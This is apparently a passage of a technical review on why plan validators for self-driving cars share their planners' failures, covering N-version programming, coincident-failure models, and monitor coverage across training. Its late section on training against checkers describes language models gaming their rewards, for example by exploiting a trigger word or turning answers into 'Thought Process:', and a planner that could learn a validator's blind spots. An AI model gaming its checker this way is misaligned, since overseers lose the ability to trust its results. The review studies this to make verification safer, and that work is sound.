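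The gains came mostly from progress. The time-to-collision score fell for every planner, and two planners had more collisions with DriveVer than without it. Their no-collision score fell by 0.2 points, which corresponds to about 24 more scenes with a collision.

The training labels may explain this. A safe and comfortable trajectory scores below 94.8 points if it makes less than about 87.5% of the possible progress. It then gets the same label as a trajectory that hits a pedestrian, and the network learns to move both towards what the human driver did. He et al. call DriveVer a safety verifier, but they trained it to detect driving that scores worse than a human's, including driving that is safe but slow.

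DriveVer raised the score of DrivoR, the strongest planner, from 93.7 to 93.8 when it first checked whether each trajectory needed improvement. When it adjusted every trajectory without checking, the score fell to 93.5.

Although DriveVer is described as a plug-in, it uses the visual encoder of DrivoR, one of the four planners, with frozen weights, so the two may miss the same road users. DrivoR gained the least of the four, but it also had the least room to improve, so the result doesn't show whether the shared encoder limited DrivoR's gain.

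### Removing plans or re-ranking them

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, compared using the same information in a scorer, which can weigh a red light against progress, and in a filter, which removes every plan that runs the light. They kept a planner called Drive-JEPA unchanged and fine-tuned a vision-language model to list facts about each scene, such as the colour of the traffic light, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the positions of other road users and the distance to the first required stop.

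The fact check tests each of the planner's 32 paths against the fact sheet. It removes a path that extends more than half a metre beyond the free width, comes within half a metre of a listed road user, enters an oncoming lane, crosses the stop line at a red light, or goes more than 3 metres past the required stop. The planner then takes the remaining path it ranks highest. The alternative is a learned re-ranker, trained on simulator outcomes, that receives the fact sheet and the five measurements for each path.

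The team tested both on Navhard, a difficult set that combines recorded scenes with simulations of what might happen after the car's first plan. The planner had an EPDMS of 41.2 alone and 43.6 with the fact check. The re-ranker scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing the facts changed the re-ranker's choice in more than a third of the scenes, so it did use them, but the path it chose agreed with all the facts only about half the time.

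This is weak evidence against learned re-ranking in general. The re-ranker was worse than the planner even without the facts, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge it is a weak baseline. They also built a stronger scorer that did not read the fact sheet. It raised the planner's score from 41.2 to 50.7, far more than the fact check did, and reduced serious failures in the simulated follow-ups from 28.6% to 18.0%.

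It is also unclear how much the facts themselves contributed. Some of the gain might come simply from replacing the planner's first choice in difficult scenes. To test this, the team built a control that switched to the next-best path in the same scenes without using the facts. The fact check beat it by 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.2. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the margin over a similar control was 3.6 points, and the interval excluded zero.

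The fact check lets an engineer look up which fact removed a path and compare it with the recording, a practical advantage that the score doesn't reflect. When the team did this for 1,221 changed scenes, the simulator confirmed the stated problem in only 40% of them. The other changes included many false rejections, which engineers can find in the log. The log doesn't help when a fact is missing from the sheet, and the vision-language model missed about a third of red lights in real scenes.

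The fact check also lacks a full veto. If all 32 paths fail, the system drives the planner's original choice, even though that path failed the check.

### When every candidate is bad

A system that takes the highest score has no built-in point at which to refuse them all. Adding such a point is harder than choosing a cut-off, because many scores have no fixed meaning from one scene to the next. Let s(o, τ) be the score of trajectory τ in scene o. Adding any number c(o) to all the scores in that scene gives

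s′(o, τ) = s(o, τ) + c(o)

and leaves their order unchanged. A scorer that trains only on which plan is better never learns the right value of c(o). It could give 0.9 to the best of several safe plans in one scene and 0.9 to the least dangerous of several crashes in another.

RAD-2's training has a similar gap. If four runs have smallest times to collision of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds, and four others have 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 seconds, the formula for Aᵢ gives both groups the same four values, leaving progress aside. Training therefore raises the score of a trajectory that came within 0.4 seconds of a collision just as much as that of one that never came closer than 2.4 seconds. A RAD-2 score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a safe drive, even though the scores lie between 0 and 1.

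Some scorers give a trajectory a score that depends on the other candidates in the pool. When Rao's team kept a pair of trajectories and changed the others, the DrivoR scorer reversed its ranking of the pair in about 5% of comparisons, and the ChainFlow scorer did so in 7% to 9%. A validator that worked this way could approve or reject a plan because of alternatives the car was never going to drive.

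An absolute threshold on a score adds a useful veto only if the score means the same thing in every scene, as a calibrated probability of collision does, and doesn't depend on the other candidates. In the example of the van and the cyclist, three trajectories that pull out might have collision risks of 85%, 90% and 95%. A scorer that only ranks them picks the one with 85%. A validator that rejects any trajectory with a risk above 0.1% blocks all three, and the car waits behind the van.

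The threshold has to apply to the safety estimate itself, because other qualities can outweigh the danger in a combined score, as they can in Autoware's ranker. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scorer that predicts each part of PDMS, combines them with the official formula and picks the highest total out of 64 candidates. Suppose one plan has a predicted no-collision score of 0.9 and is perfect otherwise, for a total of 90. A plan with no predicted risk but only 70% of the possible progress gets 87.5, so the car takes the plan with a predicted 10% risk of a crash. Since the scorer already predicts collisions separately, developers could reject the first plan on that number before ranking the rest.

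An absolute threshold cannot catch a dangerous plan that the scorer overrates. In the hypothetical planner with a thousand candidates, the crashing plan scores 98, so it would pass a minimum of 90 or even 97. A separate validator that checked only the chosen plan and missed 5% of crashing plans, independently of the scorer's errors, would reduce the chance of driving a crashing plan from 63.2% to 3.2%. With a hundred candidates, the chance would fall from 9.5% to 0.5%. A validator that made the same mistakes as the scorer would approve the crashing plan every time.

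Developers who test such a validator on randomly sampled plans will measure the wrong miss rate, because on the road it receives only plans that the scorer chose over other candidates. They need to test it on the scorer's actual choices, with the scorer choosing from as many candidates as it will in the car.

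## Why separately built programs fail on the same inputs

A developer who wants a validator that doesn't repeat its planner's mistakes could have a separate team build it. Software engineers began using this idea, called N-version programming, in the late 1970s. Several teams write a program to the same specification without consulting each other, the machine runs all the versions at once, and a voter selects the majority output. With only two versions, a disagreement can trigger a fallback. The Airbus A310 disconnected its slat and flap control system if the outputs of two such programs differed too much, and Swedish State Railways turned signals around Gothenburg red when its two programs disagreed.

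The method is appealing because two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail together on only one in a million if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson suspected that real programs would fail together more often, because people solving the same hard problem tend to make the same mistakes even when they work alone. They tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

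### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs, and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote eighteen. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The decision depended on fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of reflections fits inside a circle of a given radius.

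The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Each program had to produce 241 values per input, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

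The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst was wrong on just under 1%. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did.

Some coincidences would occur even if the failures were independent. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the probabilities that no program fails, that exactly one fails and that more than one fails are

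P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ [ p₁ / (1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇ / (1 − p₂₇) ]

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁

With the measured failure rates, P_more is about 0.000126, so independence predicts about 126 joint failures in a million inputs. The programs had ten times as many. For K joint failures in n tests, the distance from the prediction in standard deviations is

z = (K − n P_more) / √( n P_more (1 − P_more) )

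A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Knight and Leveson got 100.51.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the average suggests. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. Program 7 failed on 71 inputs. Program 12 also failed on all 71, although it was right on 99.96% of all inputs. Program 22, the least reliable of the 27, got all 71 right. It would therefore have been a better check on program 7 than program 12, even though it failed more than twenty times as often.

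### The mistakes the programmers shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. In one case, several programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs.

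Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works with exact arithmetic but can fail when the computer rounds the numbers. The mistake caused each program to fail between 71 and 206 times, but it caused two or more of them to fail on the same input only eight times.

Faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in completely different parts of the programs, also caused failures on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, trace this to what the programs compute for a particular input, rather than to similarity between the faulty lines. To show that their programs fail independently, two teams therefore have to run both programs on the same inputs and count the joint failures, because comparing lists of bugs isn't enough.

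The specification probably didn't cause the shared failures. An earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities, and Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from it. Differences in the programmers' backgrounds didn't prevent shared failures. A participant at Irvine with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

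### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor and leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had measured the quality of casual classroom programming. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the critics at length but was written by one side of the dispute.

The critics pointed to an experiment at UCLA in which testers removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one pair of identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but never tested whether the programs failed together. The critics, whose own specification had 64 pages, also thought that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left little room for different solutions. But the longer document prescribed algorithms and intermediate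 results, which left programmers with fewer choices.

Critics also said that 200 acceptance tests were too few, but the programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, lower than any failure rate published for the UCLA experiments. Knight and Leveson also cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. This may be because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

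Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that two programs can both be wrong but give different outputs, which a voter would detect. Knight and Leveson answered that a system without a majority still fails to do its job. Joseph's point is stronger for a machine that can stop safely, because a disagreement can then trigger the fallback. But it doesn't help with validators, because two validators that misjudge the same unsafe plan both approve it, so there is no disagreement to detect.

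The best evidence for Knight and Leveson's position is a later NASA experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs, and the NASA team ran them on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, even though it included John Kelly, one of their critics.

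They claimed only that independence did not hold for this problem, so a calculation that assumes it may overstate reliability, and that redundancy can still help. Groups of three programs with a majority vote failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000 on average, compared with 70 for a single program. If the failures had been independent, the rate for three would have been about 0.1 in 100,000. Voting therefore made the system roughly 17 times as reliable, whereas independent failures would have made it more than 600 times as reliable.

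### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their developers never communicate. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. This is the difficulty of the input. Two programs chosen independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

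E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input that can occur is equally difficult, so on average, two programs from the same population fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26 instead of 0.25.

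Two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and the difference is much bigger when failures are rare and concentrated in a few scenes. Suppose 1% of traffic scenes are hard, a randomly chosen program has a 10% chance of failing in each of them, and no program ever fails in the rest. A single program then fails in one scene in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together in one scene in a million, but they actually do so in one in 10,000. The first program's failure shows that the scene is hard, so the second has a 10% chance of failing too.

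Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on majority voting. In their example, a single program fails on an average of 2 in 10,000 inputs, and the failures are concentrated on about 1% of the inputs. The system needs seventeen versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, but it would need only five if the versions failed independently. If more than half of all programmers get certain inputs wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those inputs, and the failure rate can't fall below a fixed minimum.

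These distributions were invented because nobody had measured a real one. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual, since its parameters are hard to estimate. The model explains why joint failures are common but doesn't predict how often a particular planner and validator will fail together.

### Two methods with different weaknesses

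The variance appears in the formula because both programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), let the two programs come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The probability that both programs fail becomes

E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

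A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all scenes are foggy and the other half are crowded. A camera-based program fails in 1.8% of foggy scenes and 0.2% of crowded ones, while a radar-based program fails in 0.2% of foggy scenes and 1.8% of crowded ones. Each fails in 1% of scenes overall, so if their failures were independent across all scenes, both would fail in one scene in 10,000. If their failures are instead independent within each type of scene, both fail in 0.018 × 0.002 = 0.0036% of scenes, or about one in 28,000.

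For a validator, using different sensors or a different kind of calculation matters more than using a different team. But a different method does not guarantee a negative covariance between the planner's failures and the validator's. If a stopped van hides a cyclist from the camera, lidar and radar, the scene is hard for every method, and the covariance can still be positive.

### The dependence ratio

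Standards for independent verification define independence in terms of organisations. According to Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the relevant IEEE standard requires the verifier to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still build their products on the same pretrained model. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property that engineers have to measure for a given pair of systems.

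Ghanem writes about programs that language models build and test, but the calculation also works for a planner and a validator. Let b(x) be the probability that the planner proposes an unsafe plan in scene x, and t(x) the probability that the validator approves an unsafe plan there. If their errors within any one scene are independent, the probability that an unsafe plan gets through is

P(escape) = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t)

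The dependence ratio, which Ghanem calls the coincident-failure ratio, is also the actual escape rate divided by the one that independence predicts:

ρ = P(escape) / (planner's error rate × validator's miss rate on independent errors)

Suppose the planner makes an unsafe plan once in 10,000. In tests on unsafe plans from other sources, the validator misses 5%, which suggests that one plan in 200,000 will be unsafe and still approved. But if it misses 40% of this planner's unsafe plans, the true rate is one in 25,000, eight times as high. At ten plans a second, the validator would approve an unsafe plan about every 42 minutes instead of every five and a half hours.

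A ratio of 1 means that the test on independent errors predicted the escape rate correctly, not that the validator is good. A validator that misses 40% of all unsafe plans, whatever their source, has a ratio of 1 but lets through just as many as the validator with a ratio of 8. The ratio measures how far the test's 5% understated the escape rate, but safety depends on the escape rate itself, which is 40% for both validators.

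The ratio also depends on which independent errors the developer uses. If most of them are plans to drive straight into a wall, almost any validator will catch them. The planner's own errors will usually be harder to spot, so the ratio will be high even if the planner and validator have nothing in common. To find out whether shared parts cause a high ratio, the developer needs independent errors that are about as hard to spot as the planner's.

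Ghanem claims that systems built on the same model fail together across building, defending and testing software, but this is still a hypothesis. Supporting evidence includes two 2026 preprints that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents and found many joint failures. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that the old question has returned because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce.

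### A checker simple enough to be perfect

Measuring how much programs' failures depend on each other requires observing enough failures, and they are too rare at the low failure rates required of life-critical software. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at those rates.

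Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming independent failures. They start from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

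Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails when it has to act. Let p_B be the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one situation. Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. Whether the simple system is perfect is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't change from one situation to the next. For known values of p_A and p_B, a failure of the complex system therefore reveals nothing about it, and

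P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The difficulty of individual inputs doesn't affect the bound because p_B is the probability that the validator has any relevant fault, not the rate at which it fails. If a planner proposes an unsafe plan once in 10,000 plans and there is a 1% chance that its validator has such a fault, the validator will approve an unsafe plan at most once in a million plans on average. That average covers a 99% chance that the validator never lets an unsafe plan through and a 1% chance that it has a fault and might let all of them through.

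The result doesn't cover causes that affect both systems, such as a faulty shared sensor or a wrong safety requirement. For these, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C, which gives a bound of approximately

C + p_A × p_B

With Littlewood and Rushby's example values of C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is two failures in 100,000 demands. Reducing both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ would shrink their product to one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000 because of C. In a car, C would have to include every case in which the shared scene description omits the cyclist. Littlewood and Rushby chose their value of C for systems that share very little, so it is probably much too low for a validator that relies on the planner's perception.

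A common cause almost brought down an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its four engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers were supposed to control the transfer of fuel. The aircraft automatically used the one rated healthier, but that computer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate component monitored the fuel level and could signal a warning, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew landed in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the separate component always be able to trigger the warning.

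A short, hand-written collision test might qualify as possibly perfect for the scene description it receives, but a trained validator hardly can. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that a perfect or even possibly perfect machine-learning model exists for any real-world task, because failures are too easy to find. Once a developer has found a failure in the validator, p_B is 1 and the product is p_A, as if the car had no validator. The validator may still catch most unsafe plans, but that does not lower the bound.

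### Why more checkers of the same kind reach a limit

If one trained validator misses too much, a developer might add a second and a third and require all of them to approve each plan. Suppose 10% of the planner's unsafe plans fool every validator of a given family, and each validator independently misses 5% of the rest. The share that gets past k validators is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05ᵏ

| Validators | Unsafe plans missed | Prediction if all misses were independent |
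|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 0.006% |

Adding a second validator lowers the miss rate a little, adding a third barely changes it, and no number of validators gets it below 10%. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, proves this limit for chains of similar checks on language model output. Later validators help less because they check only plans that earlier ones approved, and 69% of the unsafe plans that the first validator approves are plans that every validator in the family misses. The second validator therefore misses about 71% of the unsafe plans that reach it, though it would miss only 14.5% if it checked all unsafe plans.

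Adding checks can help less than expected even if no error gets past every checker. In one of Han's calculations, half of the original answers are wrong, and a check misses 30% of the wrong ones on average, but some errors are much harder to catch than others. If the checks missed errors independently, 0.24% of the approved answers would be wrong after five checks and 0.0006% after ten. Because their misses are correlated, the shares are 4.7% and 1.8%. These figures come from a model, and the size of the gap depends on how strongly the checks are correlated.

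Han advises changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks. In the example with the 10% limit, suppose the second validator comes from a different family and misses 30% of unsafe plans, independently of what the first one misses. It misses about twice as many as the first, but together they miss only 0.145 × 0.30 ≈ 4.4%. Validators from the first family alone would miss at least 10%, however many were used.

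Every added validator can also reject safe plans. If each independently rejects 0.1% of them, five validators reject about 0.5%, or one safe plan every 20 seconds at ten plans a second. Han shows that adding checks can also make the approved answers worse. In one example, a check accepts on average 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the first check helps. But some wrong answers pass almost every time and few correct ones do, so after enough checks most of the surviving answers are wrong.

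## How a better-trained planner can make its checker less useful

Developers retrain a planner many times, and each version makes different mistakes, so the validator's miss rate can change even if nobody touches the validator. *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) sets out the theory for any program with a checker. A new version of the program gives the checker different outputs to judge, even in identical situations. The checker's coverage, the share of the program's failures that it catches, therefore depends on both the program and the checker. A programmer might fix a bug that the checker always caught and introduce one that it never catches. The program could then fail less often while more of its failures get past the checker.

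Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulated car that was learning to drive.

### Five stages of one driving network

The team used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained an end-to-end network with reinforcement learning to output driving commands, and saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5.

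A separate safety monitor stayed the same throughout. It contained no machine learning and used lidar, which the driving network did not use. The monitor compared two successive lidar measurements to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object ahead, and triggered the emergency brake if the distance was too short for the car to brake in time.

Each stage involved 2,400 trips, one for every combination of 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The default traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

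The network first drove every trip without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The simulator then replayed the recorded commands with the monitor running, but enabled the emergency brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Earlier alerts counted as false alarms. If the brake had been enabled throughout, a needless early stop might have kept the car from reaching the dangerous situation, and the team would not have learned whether the monitor could handle it.

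Coverage here is the number of crashes the monitor prevented, divided by the number that happened without it. A crash counts against the monitor if it missed the obstacle or if it braked too late. These are the results with twice the default number of pedestrians:

| Stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 73% | 0.257 |
| C2 | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 |
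| C3 | 0.68 | 70% | 0.204 |
| C4 | 0.64 | 66% | 0.218 |
| C5 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |

Without the monitor, C5 crashed a third less often than C2, but with the monitor it crashed 14% more often. Going from C3 to C4 also reduced crashes by 6% without the monitor and increased them by 7% with it. With the monitor, C5 was also worse than C2 at the other three traffic levels. The biggest reversal came with twice as many vehicles, where C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 when neither used the monitor and 18% more when both did.

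A developer who measured coverage at C2 and assumed it still held at C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

At every traffic level, the car with the monitor was still safer at all later training stages than at C1, and the monitor always prevented more than half of the crashes. But the monitor's coverage fell even though it had separate sensors, so this problem is different from the one that arises when a planner and validator share their perception.

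### Fewer errors, but harder ones

Terrosi and colleagues attribute the result to the kind of error that remains. The network learns to handle situations where the monitor used to prevent a crash, and the hazards it still creates may be ones the monitor can't handle. This is an interpretation, because they don't break the crashes down by type, but a calculation with invented numbers shows that such a shift in errors can produce both results.

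Suppose a planner makes two kinds of unsafe plan. In the first, the car drives too fast towards a stopped vehicle, and the validator rejects 95% of these plans. In the second, the car pulls out in front of a cyclist coming from behind, and the validator rejects only 10%.

| Invented numbers, per million plans | Old planner | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast towards a stopped vehicle | 90 | 10 | 10 |
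| Pulls out in front of a cyclist | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All unsafe plans | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Unsafe plans the validator approves | 13.5 | 9.5 | 18.5 |
| Coverage | 86.5% | 52.5% | 38.3% |

Update A removes easy errors and adds none. Coverage falls sharply, but the validator approves fewer unsafe plans. Update B removes the same errors but doubles the number of cyclist errors. The planner then makes 70% fewer unsafe plans than before the update, but the number of unsafe plans the validator approves rises by 37%.

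A fall in coverage is therefore no reason in itself to reject an update. If r is the rate of unsafe plans and C the coverage, an update makes the car less safe when

r_new (1 − C_new) > r_old (1 − C_old)

In the simulation with twice as many vehicles, C5 would have needed a coverage of 66% to match C2. It had 60%.

Popov and Strigini point out that an improvement is certain to help only if it corrects some failures without causing new ones. Developers can rarely guarantee this for a retrained network, because training changes its behaviour in many situations at once.

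Averaging a validator's performance over driving time can hide the problem. Suppose a validator catches 99% of unsafe plans on motorways and 80% in towns, and the car spends half its time on each. If nine out of ten unsafe plans occur in towns, the validator catches 81.9% of them overall, not the 89.5% obtained by weighting the two rates by driving time. A planner update that removes the motorway errors lowers this to 80%. The time-weighted figure is too high because it ignores a covariance: the planner produces more unsafe plans in the places where the validator misses more of them. The same effect occurs when two separately built programs fail together.

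The guarantee of Wan, Xie and colleagues avoids these problems because it holds for every planner, even the worst possible one. But it requires proof that the set of approved plans is sound, and a miss rate measured on one planner's plans doesn't prove that.

### How much one simulation can show

The simulated car was very unsafe, and without the monitor even C5 crashed every 1.8 to 3.4 kilometres, depending on the traffic. The team accepted this in order to have enough crashes to count, and presents the numbers as proof that the effect exists, not that it is common in real cars. The numbers come from one network and one monitor, and each rests on at most 600 crashes and has no confidence interval. A difference as small as the one between C3 and C4 could therefore be due to chance, though the fall in coverage from 73% to 54% almost certainly isn't.

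In this setup, the monitor's braking could prevent crashes but never cause them, although needless braking can cause crashes on a real road. The network also produced commands from moment to moment, so the monitor had no plan for the next few seconds to examine. A validator that checked such plans might have caught some of the crashes that the monitor recognised too late.

Earlier results from the same project are less clear. At a workshop, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2021) presented results for five stages. Coverage was almost the same at the first stage (75%) and the last (74%), but they concluded that the monitor was getting closer to random guessing because its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for chance, fell from 0.68 to 0.28. Most of that fall came between the first two stages, when coverage rose to 82% and the false alarm rate stayed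 the same. The coefficient fell because crashes had become rarer, so there were more false alarms per crash. This inconveniences passengers, but it doesn't mean that the monitor had become worse at preventing crashes.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest parallel is a study of language models, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models solved problems and judged each other's solutions. In mathematics, one judge rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. The weak models often contradicted themselves, which is easy to spot, while the strong ones tended to make one early mistake and then reason from it consistently.

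These were different models, though, not successive stages of one. The results also show only a loss of coverage, without the reversal. On one set of problems, a larger model was 10.3 percentage points better than a smaller one before a judge filtered their answers, and still 2.5 points better afterwards.

### Training on the checker's verdicts

Terrosi's team did not use the monitor to train the network in their simulation, and they ask whether using its alerts in training would make the loss of coverage worse. That seems likely if training rewards the planner for every approved plan, because the planner then learns to produce whatever the validator approves, including plans the validator approves by mistake.

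*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) had already trained a controller to avoid its own safety switch, using a neural network that balances a pendulum on a cart. A network that avoids the switch in that system has probably learned to be safe, because the designers could calculate a region in which the system meets every safety constraint, which nobody can do for a city street.

Most of the evidence on imperfect checkers comes from language models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of a method in which a model writes several answers to a question, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the approved answers more likely. Training values each answer relative to its group, using the same formula as RAD-2, where the planner and scorer learn from the same simulated runs.

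Suppose a planner trained this way proposes 16 unsafe trajectories in a difficult scene. The validator rejects 15 and wrongly approves one. The approved trajectory gets a value of 3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26, so training pushes the planner towards the trajectory that the validator got wrong.

If the validator's errors are random, this does little lasting harm, because it will probably reject a similar trajectory next time. Let ρ⁺ be the share of unsafe plans that it approves and ρ⁻ the share of safe plans that it rejects. On average, a safe plan then earns more reward than an unsafe one by

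J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With a miss rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 0.1%, J is 0.949, so about 95% of the training signal remains. Language models have still learned with far more noise. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. But another model collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%.

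Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built such errors into a checker for arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker but fell to 0.6% with one that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". When the checker instead wrongly rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. These outcomes depended on whether the model could find the error and repeat it, and neither the checker's overall error rate nor J predicted them.

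Checkers that nobody has sabotaged have similar weaknesses. When a model was trained against one language-model judge, 94% of its answers turned into the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that trained checkers were more accurate than hand-written rules on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit in training. Discriminative checkers were much harder to exploit than those that write out their reasoning, which is mildly encouraging for plan validators, most of which are discriminative.

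Some checker errors remain harmless. When researchers trained a model with programming tests that let some wrong programs pass, its training reward was inflated by about 8 points, but its accuracy on new problems was no worse. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### What is still conjecture for driving

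Developers already train driving planners on safety scores. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes planners that learn from PDMS, its extended version, and networks that predict those scores. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) warns that combining safety, comfort and efficiency into one number can make offline scores diverge from safety on the road. Neither survey establishes that a planner has learned to exploit the validator meant to stop it, which remains a conjecture for driving.

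In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on a score that compares its trajectory with up to three trajectories that people have rated. The standard version of the score checks the car's position only after three and five seconds, so a trajectory could wander in between without losing points. It also counts only the best match, so a planner could specialise in whichever rated trajectory is easiest to imitate. To close both loopholes during training, they checked the position every second and combined the ratings.

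In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early version of a traffic simulator exploited a speed score, getting six times the main version's score mostly by making vehicles stall. That score was for simulated traffic and was not a validator's verdict. DriveTTO's search for trajectories that a scorer rates highly is a closer example, because the scorer made worse choices from the larger pool for all six planners. Training a planner on a scorer's verdicts amounts to a similar search, except that the planner retains what it finds.

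A planner has less freedom than a language model, however, because it can't add a word that tricks its checker and can only propose paths that the car can drive. Lu's planner first learned to imitate human driving, and further training penalised it for moving far from that behaviour. Such limits may keep a planner from reaching some of its validator's errors, but they won't help when the validator misjudges paths close to ordinary driving.

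Suppose a validator misses 5% of unsafe plans, and every plan it misses involves pulling out slowly in front of a cyclist. A planner trained on the validator's verdicts could stop proposing the other unsafe plans but keep proposing these. The validator would then issue fewer vetoes, and its miss rate on this planner would approach 100%. The developers couldn't tell from the veto log alone whether the planner had become safe.

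### Measuring again after every update

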